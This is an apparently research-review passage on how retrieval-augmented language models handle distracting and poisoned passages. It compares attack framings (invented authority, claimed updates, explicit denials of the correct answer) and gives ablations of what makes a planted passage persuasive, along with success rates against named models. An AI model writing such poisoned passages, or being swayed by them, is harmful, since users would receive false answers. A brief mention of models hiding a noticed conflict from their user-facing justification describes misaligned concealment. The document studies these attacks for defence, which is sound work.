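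To check that the score predicts a loss of accuracy, they classed passages above 0.8 as hard distractors and those below 0.2 as weak ones, then added one distractor to a prompt that already contained the supporting passage. Across seven models, a weak distractor lowered accuracy on Natural Questions by 0.5 to 5.4 points and a hard one by 5.9 to 11.5 points. Larger models lost less accuracy. A hard distractor reduced Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 82.6% to 71.5% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 81.1% to 75.2%.

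Passages ranked in much the same order of distracting effect for all seven models, and Amiraz and colleagues conclude that the effect is an intrinsic property of the passage. Its size still varies a great deal between models, and a passage that strongly distracts a small model can be nearly harmless to a large one. One generated passage said it was a popular misconception that Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Its distracting effect was 1.00 for Falcon 3 3B, 0.31 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. Falcon gave that film as its answer even though the supporting passage named the right one, *Honeysuckle Rose*.

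### Why a better retriever can return worse distractors

Retrievers look for text that resembles an answer to the question, so the wrong passages they return tend to have the right names and the right kind of fact. If the question asks how many episodes are in a later season of the TV series Chicago Fire, a weak retriever might return a passage about the Great Chicago Fire of 1871, which a generator can easily dismiss. A stronger one is more likely to return the episode count for season 1.

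Cuconasu and colleagues tested this with ADORE, a retriever trained partly on passages that look relevant but aren't. Its distractors were still more harmful than Contriever's. Llama 2 scored 40.7% with one, 38.2% with two and 36.3% with four, about 1.5 to 2 points lower than with the same number from Contriever. Amiraz and colleagues found the same pattern within a ranked list: the higher an answerless passage ranked, the more distracting it was on average. Adding a reranker made the answerless passages in the top five even more distracting, since both the retriever and the reranker had now ranked them highly.

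These results don't justify choosing a weak retriever. The ADORE comparison supplied the supporting passage in every case, so it didn't measure how well ADORE finds that passage. When Cuconasu and colleagues relied on the retrievers to find the evidence, the top four passages contained an answer for 52.4% of questions with BM25 and 47.8% with Contriever, and Llama 2 was generally more accurate with BM25. A better retriever finds more answers, but its remaining mistakes are harder to spot. The net effect depends on how often the collection contains an answer.

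### One genuine passage against none

Su and colleagues compared the models' answers when given no passage and when given a single untouched passage, which often lacks the information needed to answer the question. With an ordinary prompt, all six models had lower F1 scores with the passage than without it on all three datasets. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 fell from 94.4 to 72.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 93.4 to 71.0, while GPT-4o fell only from 95.4 to 90.4.

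Much of the drop came from abstention. On HotpotQA, GPT-4 declined to answer 7% of questions without a passage and 33% with one, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only slightly, from 95.5% to 92.8%. GPT-3.5's abstentions rose only from 4% to 6%, while its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 90.4% to 81.6%, so the passage led it into errors.

The prompts explain part of GPT-4's caution. Without a passage, the models could choose "I don't know" if they were uncertain, but with one, they were told to choose it if they couldn't find the answer, and GPT-4 may have taken this to mean finding it in the passage. When Su and colleagues instead allowed the models to use their own judgement, GPT-4 scored 93.5 on Natural Questions with the same kind of passage, almost as high as without one. I think calling all of this distraction is misleading, because a developer would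 want a model answering questions about a company's internal handbook to decline when the passage is insufficient.

Many models answer even when the passages don't contain the answer and they have been told to decline. Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, tested models on questions for which none of the top five passages contained the answer, which made up 32% of Natural Questions. The models were instructed to respond "unanswerable" to these questions. Llama 2 7B did so for only 2.8% of them and gave a wrong answer to 95.8%. GPT-4o mini gave a wrong answer to 53.9%. Gemma 7B gave a wrong answer to 47.5%, but it also rejected 28.6% of the questions whose passages did contain the answer. The scoring relied on string matching, so it may have marked a few correct answers wrong because they were worded differently, but that can hardly explain rates this high.

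### Training on useless passages

Yoran and colleagues proposed training as a remedy. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on as few as 1,000 questions, each paired with a top-ranked, low-ranked or random passage, chosen with equal probability. When given random passages, the trained model did about as well as one fine-tuned without retrieval, so it had largely learned to ignore them.

Amiraz and colleagues tested whether training on harder examples works better. They took 800 questions from Natural Questions and gave each five passages in random order. In half the cases, one passage was relevant and the other four were the most distracting they could find or generate, and in the rest, all five were distracting. They compared this with training on the top five passages from an ordinary retriever. On a mixed test set, Llama 3.1 8B answered 40.3% of questions correctly without this training, 46.9% after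 training on ordinary passages and 49.4% after training on hard distractors.

The averages hide where the gain came from:

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | No relevant passage | Relevant passage present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 56.7 |
| Ordinary retrieved passages | 21.0 | 62.4 |
| Hard distractors | 32.0 | 59.8 |

Training on hard distractors mostly helped when the prompt had no relevant passage, and did slightly worse than ordinary training when it had one. Without evidence in the prompt, the model must use parametric knowledge to answer correctly, so the training apparently made it more likely to fall back on that knowledge. This is useful for trivia from Wikipedia but may be harmful in a system that answers from private documents, where the model's parametric knowledge is unreliable.

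### Does this training help against false passages?

Training a model to ignore irrelevant passages may not protect it from poisoned ones. The model can learn to ignore irrelevant passages by checking whether they answer the question, and a poisoned passage passes that check. This training might even make the model rely more on poisoned passages.

Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, provide a partial test. They made false passages by taking a passage with the correct answer and replacing that answer with a wrong one. Each test prompt contained a supporting passage, either alone or with one unrelated, distracting or false passage. The table shows F1 scores, this time for word overlap, for Llama 2 7B after different kinds of training:

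| Training | Supporting alone | Unrelated added | Distractor added | False added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 56.1 | 53.1 | 51.8 |
| Supporting passages only | 80.3 | 79.3 | 73.3 | 73.1 |
| Yoran and colleagues' mix | 80.1 | 79.3 | 74.8 | 75.5 |
| All types, with false passages | 85.5 | 85.3 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| Fang and colleagues' method | 87.2 | 86.8 | 85.1 | 86.3 |

The training mix from Yoran and colleagues contains no deliberately false passages. When a false passage was present, the model trained on this mix scored 2.4 points higher than the one trained on supporting passages alone, so a little of the robustness transferred. Another variant, trained on the top two retrieved passages, scored 73.1 and showed no transfer.

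Including false passages in the training made a much larger difference. The last method in the table computes the training loss L, a measure of error, for four versions of each question: one with the supporting passage alone and one with each type of extra passage. It then concentrates on the version that the model handles worst, with a penalty for uneven performance:

$$L_{\text{ada}} = L_{\max} + 0.1\,(L_{\max} - L_{\min})^2$$

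A second training task has the model identify the type of passage. With both parts, a false passage lowered the score by only 0.9 points, compared with 13.8 for the untrained model. The simpler method of training on all passage types achieved most of the improvement over Yoran and colleagues' mix, so the improvement doesn't depend much on the special loss. Some of it may come from the larger number of training examples, since the simpler method turns every question into four, and its score with the supporting passage alone also rose by more than 5 points.

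However, Fang and colleagues used the same answer-swapping procedure for training and testing. A swapped passage may still contain details that fit only the original answer, and a model could learn to notice the mismatch. An attacker who writes a passage from scratch can make every detail agree with the false answer, so the near-immunity in the last row may not extend to poisoned passages.

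## When does a model follow one poisoned passage over the clean ones beside it?

A generator that receives a mixed set can take its answer from the poisoned passage, a clean passage or its parametric knowledge. In the Chicago Fire example, the poisoned passage gives 24 episodes, the episode guide gives 23, and the model may also have learned 23 in training. The model is most likely to follow the poisoned passage when its parametric knowledge of the fact is weak, no clean passage gives the correct answer, and the poisoned passage includes an explanation of why other sources disagree with it. Newer models follow poisoned passages less often on average, but some recent ones still repeat certain kinds of false claim on three out of four questions.

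Often, few of the clean passages contradict the poisoned one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* used GPT-4o-mini to check the relevance of the top five passages for 50 questions from Natural Questions, with no poison in the collection. Most questions had fewer than three relevant passages. A single poisoned passage is therefore usually contradicted by at most two others, and the remaining clean passages don't answer the question.

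### Early experiments with one false passage

The first studies of knowledge conflict, a clash between a passage and what a model remembers, seemed to contradict each other. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct answer in genuine passages with a wrong one. Their models kept the remembered answer about 47% of the time, according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026). *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and the 2026 paper reports that models adopted that answer about 96% of the time.

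Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to coherence, because a swapped answer can clash with the details around it. But the two studies also used different models, and Jeripity Venkata did not run an experiment that varied coherence. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, test coherence more directly. They gave 31 open models either a one-sentence false claim or a coherent passage of about 120 tokens making the same claim. The longer version made the false answer more likely for every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. Length and coherence changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

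Xie and colleagues also found that when passages disagreed, models tended to prefer the one that matched their memory. Memory and supporting passages therefore reinforce each other. A model that remembers 23 and also receives the episode guide should be harder to mislead with a poisoned passage than a model that has only one of the two.

### How strongly the model remembers the fact

Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions from PopQA, a dataset of short factual questions about well-known and obscure subjects. Each question came with one sentence giving a false answer and no other passage. In a second version, the model first answered from memory, and the false sentence arrived in the next turn of the conversation. A third version, on 100 of the questions, told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often, in percent,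 each model gave the false answer:

| Model | False sentence alone | After answering, obscure subjects | After answering, well-known subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

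When given only the false sentence, four of the five models accepted it almost every time. Many of these cases involved no real conflict with what the model knew, since GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly without a document and Claude only 52%. But knowing the correct answer made little difference to GPT-5.5. In a version where the prompt merely reminded the model of its earlier answer, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence for 98.2% of the questions it had answered correctly and 98.3% of those it had got wrong. Only Llama showed a clear difference, following the false sentence for 56.6% of the questions it had answered correctly and 83.0% of those it had got wrong.

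Fame mattered once the model had stated an answer in the conversation. Most RAG systems skip that step and provide the question and passages together, so the first column is closer to ordinary use. However, the tests in that column did not include clean passages, as a mixed set would.

The last column shows that GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini could often resist when told to. They accepted the supplied text almost every time in the first column because they deferred to it by default, even though they had the knowledge to reject it for many questions. Most developers also want models to defer, because they add documents for the model to use.

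Fouilhé and colleagues, who used false statements about capital cities, found the link between fame and resistance in only 17 of their 31 models. It was absent in Qwen3-32B, the largest they tested, perhaps because its training text mentioned even obscure capitals often enough for it to learn them. They also found that larger models relied more on memory, partly because small models had little to rely on. The Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of a single book in the test, so they had no correct memory to override when they accepted a false author.

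### One false answer, five kinds of passage

Zhurekbay and colleagues compared five ways of promoting a false answer in a full RAG system. They planted one passage per question, retrieved five passages with Contriever, and tested eight models on 100 questions from each of three datasets:

- Plain assertion, taken from PoisonedRAG, presents the false answer as ordinary fact.
- Invented authority, from an attack called AuthChain, attributes the false answer to experts or institutions.
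- Direct injection tells the model what to answer. This is closer to prompt injection than to false evidence, and it serves as a comparison.
- A claimed update, from CorruptRAG, presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as newly confirmed.
- Explicit denial, which Zhurekbay and colleagues introduced in DenialRAG, names the correct answer, gives a reason why earlier sources got it wrong, and then rejects it.

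In DenialRAG's Chicago Fire example, the denial attributes the correct answer, 23, to older summaries that counted a two-part finale as one episode. Earlier attackers mostly avoided drawing attention to the correct answer, presumably so as not to remind the model of it. DenialRAG is based on the assumption that a model that will recall 23 anyway is easier to mislead if it is also given a reason to reject that number.

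The attack success rates on Natural Questions, without any defence, were as follows (in percent):

| Model | Plain assertion | Invented authority | Claimed update | Explicit denial | Direct injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 87 | 77 | 89 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 83 | 66 | 88 | 84 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 73 | 79 | 84 | 86 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 65 | 83 | 79 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 51 | 44 | 55 | 41 |
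| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 60 | 82 | 69 | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 38 | 76 | 44 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49 | 48 | 60 | 60 | 34 |

With 100 questions per cell, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the gap between 46% and 38% for GPT-5.5 means little. The 76% for claimed updates is higher than both by far more than that margin. The same framing also did best against GPT-5.5 on HotpotQA, at 91% compared with 57% for the runner-up, and on MS-MARCO, at 69% compared with 53%.

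No framing worked best on every model. Denial was the most effective on Mistral, while claimed updates were the most effective on GPT-5.5. Invented authority was far more effective than plain assertion on the small open models and GPT-4o-mini, but no more effective on GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek. The success rate of direct injection ranged from 34% on DeepSeek to 92% on GPT-5.2.

### Why a claimed update is hard to reject

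Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that claimed updates work well against GPT-5.5 because they explain why the model's memory differs from the passage, which seems plausible to me. A passage that only gives the number of episodes as 24 contradicts a model's memory of 23, and that is a reason to doubt the passage. If the passage adds that 23 was the old figure, it no longer contradicts that memory. The model's memory can't show what changed after training ended, and rejecting every claimed update would also block newer facts, which are one of the main reasons to use retrieval.

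Uncertainty about recent events doesn't explain every case equally well. Season 4 of Chicago Fire finished in 2016, so its episode count won't change, and a model could reject a claimed update without knowing any recent news. The study doesn't separate questions about fixed facts from questions about changeable ones, which would test this explanation. If claimed updates worked equally well on both, uncertainty about recent events couldn't be the whole explanation, and models might be accepting anything that looks like a correction.

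*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments that compared stable facts with ones that change over time or that people dispute. A fact's changeability was the strongest and most consistent predictor that a passage would fail to persuade a model, ahead of how well known the fact was. This suggests that a fact's being open to change is not enough to make a model abandon its answer. However, the experiments measured how far competing text shifted answers in general, so they don't rule out a special advantage for passages that announce an update.

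The labels in the table also overlap. The original form of CorruptRAG names the correct answer in order to dismiss it, which makes it partly a denial. AuthChain adds recent dates to its invented endorsements, and the DenialRAG example cites updated records. CorruptRAG remained effective when individual words about recency or correctness were removed, but each version kept the rest of the wording and so still implied an update. Because the table compares whole attacks, some of the difference between columns may come from the attacks' length or style.

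### What the denial contributes

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested the parts of their own attack separately by removing or moving one at a time. They ran each version on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-flash. Averaging their results over the three datasets gives these attack success rates:

| Version of the passage | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full passage | 75.3 |
| Denial cut to one sentence | 70.7 |
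| Denial that doesn't name the correct answer | 66.5 |
| Key terms from the question removed | 65.2 |
| Denial moved to the end | 63.3 |
| No denial | 58.2 |

Removing the denial lowered success by 17.1 points, more than any other change. A one-sentence denial was nearly as effective as the full explanation. Not naming the correct answer lowered success by almost nine points. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't connect a vague correction to the specific answer it would otherwise give.

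Moving the denial to the end caused a 12-point drop, which is most of the drop caused by removing it. The paper suggests that the model may recover the correct answer before it reaches the denial. I'm less sure, because a generator processes the whole prompt before it produces its first word. A late denial may simply have less influence on how the model interprets the claim before it.

The loss from removing the question's key terms is harder to interpret, because those terms help the passage get retrieved as well as persuade the model. Retrieval probably did not limit the full passage's success. In a separate test on Natural Questions, Zhurekbay and colleagues placed the full passage directly among the five passages, and the rates for Mistral and Llama were 89% and 88%, the same as with ordinary retrieval.

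The ablation left out GPT-5.5, where explicit denial appears not to have helped. On that model, it averaged 39.7% across the three datasets, while plain assertion averaged 40.7%. Zhurekbay and colleagues explain the denial's weakness on stronger models by suggesting that naming the correct answer may give them something specific to check. The 17-point effect therefore describes the four models in the ablation and can't be assumed to hold for the newest ones.

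### Invented authority against supporting passages

In the main DenialRAG comparison, nobody controlled how many of the clean passages supported the correct answer. *One Shot Dominance* (2025), which introduced AuthChain, includes an experiment that did. The researchers chose 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval and assumed that GPT-4 and GPT-4o knew the answers too. They made false documents by changing the answer in genuine ones, then produced a second version of each with an invented endorsement. Finally, they mixed the false documents with genuine ones that gave the correct answer. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer, in percent:

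| Share of correct documents | GPT-3.5, plain | GPT-3.5, with authority | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, with authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.6 | 71.7 | 17.9 | 55.5 |
| 67% | 14.5 | 52.1 | 7.6 | 43.5 |
| 75% | 7.6 | 47.0 | 2.5 | 46.1 |

This is the clearest case in which all three sources compete. When memory and most of the documents agreed on the correct answer, GPT-4o almost never gave the plain false document's answer. When the false document included an endorsement, GPT-4o gave its answer nearly half the time. The plain version had the same weakness as the passages of Longpre and colleagues. The endorsement also repeats the false answer and adds a recent date, so authority itself may account for only part of the difference.

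The main results in the same paper understate how persuasive the endorsements were. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, a text containing only the authority material succeeded on 48% of questions, compared with 44% for plain assertion. But Contriever retrieved the authority text for only 65% of questions, compared with 97% for plain assertion. Dividing the success rate by the retrieval rate suggests that, when retrieved, the authority text succeeded roughly 74% of the time and plain assertion 45%, assuming the system rarely gave the attacker's answer without retrieving the planted text. The complete attack, which adds material matched to every part of the question, reached the top five for 94% of questions and succeeded on 81%.

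Accurate passages can also gain influence by closely matching the question. The researchers rewrote genuine supporting documents so that each one covered the whole question in a connected way, as a guiding passage would. When three quarters of the documents were poisoned, this rewriting raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79.7% to 88.2% and GPT-3.5's from 60.7% to 75.7%. A poisoned passage evidently gains some of its influence from being the only text in the set that addresses the exact question, which ordinary supporting passages rarely do.

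### Newer models are not uniformly harder to mislead

Zhurekbay and colleagues divided their models into a cheaper group (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini) and a frontier group (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash). The next table gives their averages for each group, and then averages for the three larger OpenAI models calculated from their results. All figures are percentages over the three datasets.

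| Framing | Cheaper group | Frontier group | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assertion | 54.7 | 42.8 | 34.0 | 53.7 | 40.7 |
| Invented authority | 73.9 | 49.3 | 52.0 | 63.0 | 38.0 |
| Direct injection | 77.8 | 57.8 | 45.3 | 94.0 | 54.7 |
| Claimed update | 76.5 | 64.7 | 45.7 | 84.3 | 78.7 |
| Explicit denial | 83.5 | 53.2 | 52.3 | 69.3 | 39.7 |

Every framing was less effective on the frontier group, but the drop was 30.3 points for denial and only 11.8 for claimed updates. The 11.8-point figure is misleading because it averages two models that resisted claimed updates fairly well with two that hardly resisted them. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 were more susceptible to claimed updates than the cheaper group's average. The groups differ more in price and capability than in age, since GPT-5-mini is newer than GPT-4o.

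Among the OpenAI models, every framing misled GPT-5.2 more often than GPT-4o, and GPT-5.5 less often than GPT-5.2. The increase from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 depends heavily on the low rates for GPT-4o, and other studies got much higher ones. On Natural Questions, the paper that introduced AuthChain reports 81% for GPT-4o, while Zhurekbay and colleagues measured 51%. For CorruptRAG, the original paper reports 85%, and Zhurekbay and colleagues measured 44%. They tested only questions that the system answered correctly without poison, which would lower the rate somewhat, and they used newly generated passages. The version of GPT-4o may also have differed. If the older figures are closer to the truth, GPT-5.2 was no easier to mislead than GPT-4o with these two framings.

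The comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is more reliable because both models' figures come from the same study. GPT-5.5 gave the attacker's answer far less often for denial, invented authority and direct injection, but only 5.6 points less often for claimed updates (false claims that the facts have changed).

### Resistance through knowledge or caution

A low attack success rate can reflect correct answers or refusals to choose. Zhurekbay and colleagues report neither accuracy nor abstention for these tests, so the 38% attack success rate for invented authority on GPT-5.5 doesn't imply that the model answered correctly in the other 62% of cases. Their filter also doesn't establish what the model already knew, because a system can pass it by reading the answer from a supporting passage.

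The string match also counts claims that the model mentions without accepting, which could inflate the results for claimed updates in particular. A model might report that older sources give 23 and a newer one gives 24, without endorsing either, and the attack would still count as a success. Only reading the responses would show whether this explains much of the 76% for GPT-5.5.

In one experiment in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions on psychology, economics and health. They kept only the 86 that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. They then added a document arguing for a wrong option and asked for a letter and a short justification. The models still chose the document's answer in most cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their original answers more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash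 and two open models.

Across the study's own questions and two existing benchmarks, only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict. Every model was much more likely to keep the correct answer when it pointed out the conflict. This doesn't prove that mentioning a conflict protects the answer, since a model that finds the document unconvincing will probably both object to it and ignore it. In the most common failure, the model adopted the false answer with no sign that it had noticed the conflict. Gemini and the open models sometimes noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the justification that a user would see.

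The researchers also gave the models practical tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from the false document. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most likely to refuse these tasks, while GPT-5.4 usually did them and corrected the error. Either behaviour would lower an attack success rate, but only correcting the error gives the user the right information. Plausibility affected all five models, which flagged nearly all of the least believable documents but only about a quarter of the most believable ones. Each prompt contained a single document, so the study can't show whether adding a supporting passage would have prompted more objections.

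Post-training, which follows a model's initial training to predict text, can shift this balance without adding much knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions when a statement contradicted the model's remembered answer. The post-trained Qwen3 models gave the remembered answer 12.7 points less often than their base models. The Ministral-3 Instruct models gave it 20.9 points more often, and the Reasoning versions 5.0 points less often. These differences help explain why resistance doesn't rise steadily from one release to the next.

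### Signals inside the model

Fouilhé and colleagues looked for the point inside the network where a model settles on one answer. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and they treated each layer's intermediate state as if it were the final one to see which answer it favoured. In every model family they tested, the remembered and the false answer separated clearly only in the second half of the layers.

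Other work looks for the components responsible, mainly among attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another. Jin and colleagues reported in 2024 that some heads mainly support the remembered answer and others the one in the prompt, and that disabling selected heads changes how strongly the model favours each. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) confirmed that strengthening or weakening particular heads changes how often a model gives the true answer, but a head's effect varied with the subject of the question, more so in larger models. Li and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Fouilhé and colleagues, found that heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly. A developer therefore can't expect to fix the problem by turning off a few heads.

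*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes two approaches that don't depend on single heads. The first splits a model's internal state into many separate features, finds those associated with relying on memory or on the prompt, and adjusts them to push the model toward either source. In the second, Minder and colleagues fine-tuned models to choose between the two sources and found a single direction in one layer that controls how much the model relies on the prompt.

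A similar pattern appears when an image contradicts facts a model learned in training. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found that a small set of heads in the upper layers determined whether the output followed the image or the learned facts. Attention pushed the output towards the image, while the feed-forward layers, which store much of a model's factual knowledge, pushed it towards the learned facts. The heads also revealed which part of the image had caused the conflict. An equivalent signal for text might identify the passage behind a suspicious answer, but the study tested only images.

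Most of these experiments test one false claim against the model's memory, without any supporting passages. They also measure whether an answer comes from the prompt or from memory, so a genuine update should look much the same as a false one. Reducing a model's reliance on its prompt would make it ignore some poisoned passages and some of the new information that the developer added retrieval to supply.

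## Do additional clean passages weaken a poisoned one?

Extra clean passages weaken a poisoned one mainly when they state the correct answer. Distractors and unrelated passages lower the share of poisoned text but don't contradict the attacker's claim, and in controlled tests they barely improve the generator's answers. Passages that state the correct answer help far more, although a single one often doesn't undo the damage.

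### Three ways to lower the poisoned share

Suppose the generator receives four passages for the Chicago Fire question. Two are poisoned and give 24 episodes, and two are distractors about ratings and renewals. The poisoned share is 50%. Three different changes would lower it to 33%:

| Change | Passages giving 24 | Passages giving 23 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two distractors | 2 | 0 | 6 |
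| Add two episode guides | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Remove one poisoned passage | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Only the episode guides support the answer 23, though people often call all of these dilution. A developer who raises k can't choose between distractors and guides, because the retriever adds whatever ranks next. That is often a distractor. In Korn's test on Natural Questions, only 31% of questions had a passage marked as containing the answer among Contriever's top ten.

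### The mixing experiments of Su and colleagues

Su and colleagues posted their experiments in December 2024, and the six models they tested are now old. They put selected passages directly in the prompt, so the model always received them. The model then picked the correct answer, the attacker's answer or "I don't know" from a list. Because the list included the correct answer even when no passage did, the models probably looked more robust than they would in an ordinary RAG system.

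The scores for a single passage are a useful baseline. These are F1 scores on Natural Questions with an ordinary prompt:

| Model | Poisoned passage | No passage | Untouched passage | Guiding passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0 | 91.5 | 87.4 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4 | 35.5 | 94.4 | 72.5 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8 | 95.4 | 90.4 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.4 | 80.8 | 77.3 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.0 | 91.3 | 83.9 | 98.0 |
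| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.4 | 93.4 | 71.0 | 93.8 |

Removing the only poisoned passage, so the model had only its parametric knowledge, raised F1 by 34 to 59 points. Replacing it with the top-ranked untouched passage from the original collection raised F1 by 12 to 40 points.

Su and colleagues then mixed passages in three ways. With k fixed at 10, they raised the number of poisoned passages from one to five, and F1 fell steadily for every model on Natural Questions. Next, they kept one poisoned passage and increased the number of untouched ones. F1 stayed nearly flat on all three datasets, even though the poisoned share was falling. Finally, they combined zero to five poisoned passages with zero to five guiding passages. The guiding passages consistently raised F1 and helped most when many passages were poisoned, partly because there was more lost accuracy to recover.

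Guiding passages are worded for the question, so these gains are closer to the maximum possible from supporting passages than to what normal retrieval would produce.

### Is it the number of poisoned passages or their share?

Su and colleagues hypothesised from the flat curve that the number of poisoned passages matters more than their share, at least when the generator receives few passages. They add that poisoned passages match the question so closely that they dominate the clean ones.

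The experiment with k fixed at 10 can't test the hypothesis, because the number of poisoned passages determines their share (one is always 10% and five are always 50%). Each additional poisoned passage also replaces a clean one that might have supported the correct answer. The case for the hypothesis therefore depends on the experiment with one poisoned passage, where the share fell but the number stayed the same. But many clean passages don't contain the answer, so the flat curve is equally consistent with generators that weigh the passages offering an answer and mostly disregard the others.

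Let p be the number of poisoned passages, s the number of passages that state the correct answer, and k the total number of passages. Adding distractors lowers the poisoned share, p/k, but doesn't change p or the ratio p/(p + s). Adding guiding passages lowers the ratio without changing p, and F1 rises, so p alone can't explain F1. The ratio alone can't explain it either, because when no passage states the correct answer, the ratio is 1 whether there is one poisoned passage or five, yet adding poisoned passages lowered F1.

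Treating the model's memory as one more source would account for both results. As an invented illustration, suppose that the pull of the false answer is

$$\frac{p}{p+s+m}$$

where m is the weight of a correct memory. With m = 1 and no supporting passages, one poisoned passage has a pull of 1/2 and five have a pull of 5/6. Adding two guiding passages to the single poisoned one reduces its pull to 1/4, while adding distractors changes nothing. This matches the direction of all three results, though real generators surely don't give every passage equal weight.

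Another set of scores from the same paper allows a rough check. Su and colleagues planted five poisoned passages for each HotpotQA question and retrieved ten passages with Contriever. Poisoned passages rank very high on this dataset, so most sets probably contained all five. If only the number mattered, every model should have done worse than with one poisoned passage alone. If only the share mattered, every model should have done better, because the share fell from 100% to about 50%. The F1 scores fit neither prediction:

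| Model | One poisoned passage alone | Ten retrieved passages, five planted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 38.1 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4 | 45.4 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 50.3 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.1 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 40.4 | 56.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.8 | 65.2 |

With about 100 questions, the gaps for GPT-4 and GPT-4o are small enough to be noise, but the drop for GPT-3.5 and the gains for Llama 3 70B and Claude are too large for that. Claude declined to answer 64% of the questions when given one poisoned passage, so much of its gain may come from declining less often. Still, repetition seems to have hurt the weakest models most, while some stronger ones used the clean passages.

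### The same words in more passages

More poisoned passages usually bring more text and more invented detail, so a larger effect might come from the content rather than the number of passages. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) separated these factors by presenting the same 160 words of evidence for one side of a disputed question, in the same order, as either one record or four 40-word records. They then measured how much probability the model gave to that side's answer compared with the opposite answer.

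When all the words came from one document, splitting them into four records raised that probability by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and question set. When the words came from four separate sources, merging them into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. In a control where the number of slots, the labels and the total length were identical, splitting still added influence in all 16 comparisons.

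The finding matters for ordinary RAG systems too, because they split records whenever they cut a document into chunks and retrieve several of them. A long document, poisoned or honest, could then act like several short ones. The tested models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and they scored two fixed answers instead of writing their own. In another test with invented products, the effect varied by model and sometimes reversed.

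Liu and colleagues also describe two results from 2026. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim could overturn models' preference for more credible sources. Ross and colleagues found that duplicates and paraphrases of a correct document added little accuracy, while varied documents added a lot. A few independent episode guides may therefore be a better defence than ten copies of the same one.

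Models also favour the better-supported answer when both answers are valid. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) used 200 questions that each had two valid answers. One document supported one answer, and one to three documents supported the other. As the imbalance grew, Llama 3.3 70B increasingly left out the answer supported by a single document, and its performance fell by up to 8% when it received all the documents in one prompt. Several poisoned passages can outweigh a single passage that supports the correct answer in the same way.

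However, more false text doesn't always do more harm. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), adding contradictory sentences hardly changed a model's accuracy or confidence as long as the prompt contained enough correct evidence, even when there were as many contradictory sentences as correct ones. The researchers attribute this to the model's preference for text that agrees with what it already knows. The contradictory sentences were not written to persuade, as a poisoned passage can be, so an attacker's text might have more effect.

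Planting more passages can also have little effect when the attack already succeeds on most questions. The attack in *InceptionRAG* (2026) succeeded on over 91% of Natural Questions items and over 92% of HotpotQA items with the smallest number of planted passages tested, so planting more could add only a few points. On MS-MARCO, where retrieval was harder, planting more passages raised the success rate significantly. Some of that increase probably occurred because each extra passage made the retriever more likely to return at least one.

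### How much can 100 questions show?

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested depth with their explicit denial, the passage that names the correct answer and explains it away. They always included this one poisoned passage and filled the remaining k − 1 places with clean passages from the retriever. The attack success rates on Natural Questions, in percent, were:

| Retrieval depth (k) | Poisoned share | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
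|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 87 | 86 |
| 3 | 33% | 87 | 90 |
| 5 | 20% | 89 | 88 |
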